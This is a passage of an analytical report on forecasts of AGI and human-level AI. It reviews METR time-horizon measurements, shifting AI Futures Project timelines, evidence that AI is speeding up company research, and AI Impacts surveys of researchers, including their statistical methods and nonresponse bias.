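Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, and people and organisations change how they work to use those products. The first stage can be very fast, while the last takes decades. Factory owners got little from electric motors at first because they used them to replace steam engines in buildings designed for steam. They gained much more once they redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers, about 40 years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar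 reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, nothing dramatic would happen on the day a model met some definition of AGI.

This is a good argument about the wider economy, and it would hold even if machines matched people at every mental task. It applies less well to AI research, where the developer and the customer are the same company and nobody has to persuade a hospital or a regulator. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies disclose about their use of AI in this work. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90 per cent of the code that the company adopted, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. People still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions. These figures come from the companies, and a day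 of an AI agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's.

### How long a task can a machine finish?

The organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, produced the most widely cited measure of progress in these years. Its staff time skilled people on computing tasks that range from seconds to many hours, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's time horizon. In simplified form, if *h* is the horizon and a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

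1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model finishes 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 3-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. The time is always the person's, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At a steady 4 months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours in a year, which is more than two working weeks.

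By then METR was running out of long tasks. If a model solves nearly every task in the collection, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks, so METR can't locate it on the curve. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave a figure of "at least 16 hours". It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

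It is also unclear how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used METR's horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the method's weaknesses huge and admitted that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

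In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the measure also exaggerates what models can do at work. METR needs tasks that it can automatically mark as passed or failed, so they are tidier than most jobs. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. This is strong evidence against using the chart to forecast what models will do in an office, but weaker evidence against the trend itself, since real tasks could show the same growth after a delay.

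### The claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. The ARC Prize Foundation had just published a near-perfect score for Astra on one version of its test, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI, so a high score on one test can't meet it.

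Two early members of the AGI community weren't convinced either. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. His standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI, since people don't meet it. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. Doing nothing he couldn't do is an odd complaint about a machine that is supposed to match people, but it makes more sense given Agüera y Arcas's observation that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which would have to surpass them.

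Mathematics soon became a harder case for people who think that models lack creativity. In November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. thezvi reported in *AI #196*, a weekly news digest, that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof holds, few people could say they could have done the same. But mathematics is also the kind of subject in which developers can most easily train a model on its own successes and failures, because a proof is either valid or not.

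### The forecasts of November 2026

By September 2026, some people in mainstream AI were warning about the speed of progress. Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others wrote in a paper that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

On 5 November METR published the findings of four of its researchers, who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They used a score that combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about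 question difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. The extra is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in August the most aggressive forecast at the AI Futures Project had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They meant a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

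The group had changed its dates several times. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* covered an earlier revision in the opposite direction, and thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland on his latest revision.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AI that programs without human help | Most likely 2027 |
| December 2025 | The same | The 2030s |
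| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to its human programmers | Kokotajlo: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029; Lifland: about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Both: likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the dates clearly moved later and then earlier again within 20 months. Around the start of 2026, other people were also moving their dates later. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the Irish Examiner (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*) that these people had noticed how uneven AI's performance was. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but revisions this large also show how heavily such forecasts depend on the last few months of data.

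Readers can't check the most important part of the evidence. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the supporting data from the public version, saying the data would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic offered one of METR's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. But METR takes no money from AI companies, and thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were hoping for.

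OpenAI published richer data about its own research later that month, and on a similar measure it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. The two companies may really differ, or one of the measures may be misleading. Until someone explains the gap, a doubling at Anthropic is not good evidence that the rate has doubled everywhere.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with what people were inferring from them. He thinks growth in the computing used for experiments, rather than training, is a likely cause of the acceleration. His main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is only one occupation. People who expect AGI to take much longer often accept that AI research will be automated, but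 they think the next step will be slow because a machine would need data from other fields that nobody has collected. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it should not have changed their minds.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd, whose 2025 article on AGI had struck many readers as hype. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

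## 2016 to 2026: what surveys of researchers show

Most AI researchers never publish a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has confidentially asked thousands of them for one. It contacts everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI conferences, so the respondents are mainstream researchers almost by definition.

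The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question is about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both standards are harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to beat people rather than match them.

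*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the dates from the first three rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for that round come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Asked in | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
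| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 16 months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. AI Impacts also widened its sample. The 2016 survey and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went only to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more publications and conferences. Authors from the new venues held much the same views as those from the old ones, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

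In 1972 the median respondent to Michie's poll thought human-level AI was 50 years away. In 2016 researchers expected HLMI in 45 years, so the wait had shortened by only five years in four decades, if the two definitions are similar enough to compare. By the end of 2024 the expected wait had fallen to 18 years. Of the 27-year drop since 2016, eight years come from the passage of time and 19 from a change of opinion.

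The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years. The Stanford panel's report, published the same year, found no general-purpose AI in any current approach. The two are compatible, since something with a 10 per cent chance probably won't happen. But someone who read only the report would not have guessed that the typical researcher saw any serious chance of HLMI by 2025.

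Technical knowledge doesn't account for all the disagreement. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. The two groups published at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers. The difference in their forecasts was still statistically significant in 2022 and 2023.

### From many answers to one date

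AI Impacts calculates these dates from an average of all the respondents' forecasts, although people often describe them as the median researcher's forecast. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 60. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a type of curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100 per cent, to each respondent's three pairs. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

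Suppose there are three respondents, who think HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 5, 20 and 100 years. With the simplest kind of gamma curve, their forecasts look like this:

| Respondent's even chance | Within 10 years | Within 18 years | Within 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 75% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 20 years | 29% | 46% | 82% |
| 100 years | 7% | 12% | 29% |
| Average of the three | 37% | 50% | 71% |

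The group's date is 18 years away, although none of the respondents chose it. If the most sceptical respondent had said 1,000 years instead of 100, the group's date would have moved only to 22 years, while a plain average of the three dates would have risen from 42 years to 342. The method's lower sensitivity to extreme answers is a good reason to use it, because a few very late answers badly distorted the averages in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

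The method has two drawbacks. A gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so it can't properly represent someone who thinks HLMI will never happen. The single date also hides how far apart the respondents are. The statistical uncertainty around the group's curve was smaller in 2023 than the year before, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people responded, not because they agreed more.

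### The missing half-century

In the latest round, the group's date for the full automation of labour came 56 years after its date for HLMI. Logically it shouldn't come later at all, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any job.

thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people to sit unused for several generations. Slow adoption would be a natural explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor's factory owners are a good example of it. But both questions tell respondents to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, so adoption can explain the gap only if many people ignored that instruction.

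AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from differences between respondents. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they point to differences in how the questions were asked. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the question on full automation first had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

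Thinking about a surgeon probably makes full automation seem harder. "Every task" is abstract, and an AI researcher may picture tasks that fit in a benchmark, whereas surgery brings to mind dexterity, emergencies and responsibility for a patient's life. If so, the later date comes from people who have thought about what full automation includes, which is a reason to take it seriously. But naming the hardest job they can imagine may simply put people in a pessimistic mood.

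A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Even the later of these dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates was not just an effect of the wording.

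As a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. This avoided asking about general intelligence. If someone has worked on speech for ten years and thinks the field covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast and far from the one for full automation. This method assumes that the last part of the distance is no harder than the first, which experience with self-driving cars has made difficult to believe.

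Given these effects, 2042 and 2098 are only rough estimates of what the field believes. The changes between rounds are more reliable because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly the same. Both dates have become much earlier since 2022.

### Attitudes to the goal

A researcher can expect HLMI in 2060 and consider it either urgent or irrelevant. Several surveys asked more directly about attitudes.

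In 2016 Oren Etzioni polled the AAAI Fellows, an honorary group of senior AI researchers, on when the field would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never happen.

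Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. But his last dated option covered everything from 26 years to thousands, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. His poll and that year's AI Impacts survey gave the public very different impressions of similar opinions. The AI Impacts respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061, so most of them would have chosen Etzioni's last dated option too.

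In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Of the 327 people in their target group who replied, 57 per cent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and 58 per cent agreed that understanding AGI's potential development should be a priority for NLP researchers. At least in their opinions, these respondents do not seem to have neglected AGI, but they were only about 5 per cent of the people the survey was meant to represent.

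In the 2022 survey, Michael's team also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average respondents guessed that 47 per cent would. They may have overestimated because believers in scaling were prominent and talked a lot. If believers had been keeping quiet for fear of their reputations, respondents should have underestimated how many there were.

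In 2025 most researchers still doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. An AAAI panel on the future of AI research, chaired by Francesca Rossi of IBM, received 475 responses to a survey, about two thirds of them from people at universities. In the survey, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before the direct pursuit of AGI, according to 77 per cent, but 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people knew how to control AGI systems fully.

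Respondents were not asked when AGI would arrive, though news reports often used the 76 per cent as evidence that it was far away. They also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and a researcher who considered them a new method could have said that scaling alone would fail and still have expected AGI within ten years.

In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, also published in 2025, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, which is closer to the dismissive attitude that Russell complained about. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and safety researchers differed from most of their colleagues. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different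 goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. This suggests that much of the disagreement was between people who had studied arguments about advanced AI and people who hadn't, though people who are already worried may also be more likely to study them.

The most direct evidence of researchers' goals is a survey by Bertram Højer and colleagues, who asked 303 researchers in AI, linguistics, cognitive science and related fields about the word "intelligence". Only 29 per cent considered current language systems intelligent, and 16.2 per cent saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research. Those with this goal were more likely to consider current systems intelligent. Some of the 303 study people rather than machines, so the share with this goal may be higher among AI researchers alone. Still, the result fits the view that most academics in 2025 were not pursuing AGI,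 even though the largest companies openly were.

### Three polls from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

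People who quote the 2050 figure often leave out the condition. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. Without the condition, the chance therefore reaches 50 per cent some time after 2050. Although the panel was recent, it was more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents of 2024, whose definition also covered physical work.

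The panel's questions can be hard to interpret. In November 2025 a commenter in the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected that the institute had reported guesses about a future vote as probabilities. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because the average would be the same if every expert were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, and the rapid scenario would then have no chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected its report.

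*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that programs would progress from assistants to developers that work on their own, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful of explosive growth than company staff.

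The academics' caution resembles the majority view in the AI Impacts surveys. The median respondent gave an even chance to the argument that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. But the median chance given to vastly superhuman AI was only 10 per cent within two years of HLMI, and 60 per cent within 30 years. Most researchers treated human-level AI and an intelligence explosion as separate questions, much as the Asilomar panel had in 2009.

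The third poll is the most recent and the weakest. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for.

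| Cybernews respondents' view | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| It could arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| It will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |
| It needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |

The first three rows add up to 66 per cent, or 68 of the 103 respondents, and 54 respondents said that a breakthrough was needed, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Those respondents thought that AGI needed a breakthrough but did not think it was far away. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* headed its discussion of the breakthroughs with the question of whether superintelligence was still out of reach, but the respondents' dates for AGI were much earlier than that heading suggests.

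This poll can't show how common these views are. Even with a random sample of 103 people, the 22.3 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Contributors to preprints, which aren't peer reviewed, could take part alongside established researchers. The poll also followed a month of alarming news about AI, including the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could kill everyone.

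### People who don't reply

In most of these surveys, the large majority of the people invited didn't answer. Suppose that a share *r* of them reply and a share *p* of those agree with some claim. If everyone who kept silent disagrees, the true share is *r* × *p*. If all of them agree, it is

*r* × *p* + (1 − *r*)

If 10 per cent of a group responds to a survey and 60 per cent of those respondents agree with a statement, the share of the whole group who agree could be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent. A margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it measures only chance variation in drawing a random sample. Etzioni's survey had a much higher response rate, 41 per cent, but the share of all fellows who put superintelligence more than 25 years away, or ruled it out, could still have been anywhere from 38 to 97 per cent. A median is even less certain, because when more than half the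 group doesn't respond, the true median could in principle be any date.

The extremes require everyone who didn't reply to hold the same opinion, which is very unlikely. It is more plausible that people on one side are twice as likely to reply as people on the other. If those who agree are more likely to reply, the true share in the first example falls from 60 to 43 per cent, which is no longer a majority. If those who disagree are more likely to reply, it rises to 75 per cent. The AAAI panel's 76 per cent is less vulnerable to this bias, because even if doubters were twice as likely to reply, 61 per cent of the whole group would still doubt that scaling is enough.

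In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that her 2023 survey's 15 per cent response rate was ordinary. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found an expected response rate of about 10 per cent for those with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went to slightly fewer, 18,459 working addresses. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have a biased sample, so her other arguments matter more.

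AI Impacts paid respondents and sent them many reminders, which should have brought in people with no strong views. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people quit after seeing what the survey was about. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence against the suspicion that people worried about AI dominated the survey. It is less useful for assessing the HLMI date, because researchers who think all such forecasting is silly might decline even an invitation this general.

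AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66 per cent of the average rate. They made up roughly a tenth of those invited, so they would be about 6.6 per cent of respondents, and correcting for this can't move any result by more than 3.4 percentage points. People who had studied in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the average rate, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a balanced sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

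The measured biases are small, and the one that most affects the estimated date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) makes it look further away than it should. Nobody has measured the opinions of the researchers who did not respond. The fall in the response rate from 21 to 10 per cent could also have affected the trend, though the largest change in the estimated HLMI date came between two surveys with similar response rates.

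### People the surveys miss

AI Impacts draws its survey sample from researchers who publish at certain conferences, and the leading companies now publish much less there. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers think these companies' researchers are probably under-represented. For the last round, they invited people who had published in 2023, so anyone who had stopped publishing by then would be missing.

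Anthropic surveyed its own staff, including people who were not researchers. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while 5 per cent of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

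Company staff see new models before anyone else and use them all day, which helps them judge what the models can do. But optimists are more likely to join, as Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out, and staff often own part of the company. Their answers can't show how much each of early access, optimism and ownership matters. Interviews don't solve this problem either. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading companies in 2026, but SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached them through its own contacts and that safety researchers were over-represented.

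Including company researchers would change the HLMI date less than people might expect. Suppose they make up a tenth of the field, the survey missed all of them, and every one is certain HLMI will arrive by 2030. Adding them would move the group's date from the year when everyone else's average curve reaches 50 per cent to the year when it reaches 44. To justify a much larger change, someone would have to argue that company researchers know better than the rest, not just that the survey left them out.

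The survey's age is a more serious limitation. The last AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3's score on the original ARC test. They hadn't seen GPT-5, the time horizons of 2026 or companies using AI for much of their own programming. Their estimate of 2042 is the most recent in the series, and it is nearly two years old.

### Forecasts that have come due

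Some of the forecasts about particular tasks are now old enough to check. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by late 2022. They expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The model used far more computation than a student could in the time allowed, and DeepSeek reported the result itself, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late.

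The same respondents expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years. In 2023, when that time had passed, researchers still expected this to happen in the future. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. So before ChatGPT, researchers expected AI to master many tasks too soon and some of the most intellectual ones much too late. This pattern is consistent with Moravec's paradox.

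Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. Todd's comparison found that AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2025 the institute asked its panel whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems. If the proof that Claude helped to write holds up, it took about a year to reach a result that the more doubtful quarter gave a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2040.

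Underestimating progress in mathematics weakens the case for deferring to the typical researcher about how far away a purely mental form of AGI is. It doesn't necessarily mean that 2042 is too late for HLMI, which also requires machines to do physical tasks such as folding laundry. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who became wary of speculation after the AI winters and still prefer rigorous results to predictions. The researcher now finds it very hard to get them to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon. Some reply that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but they seem to live as they did before.
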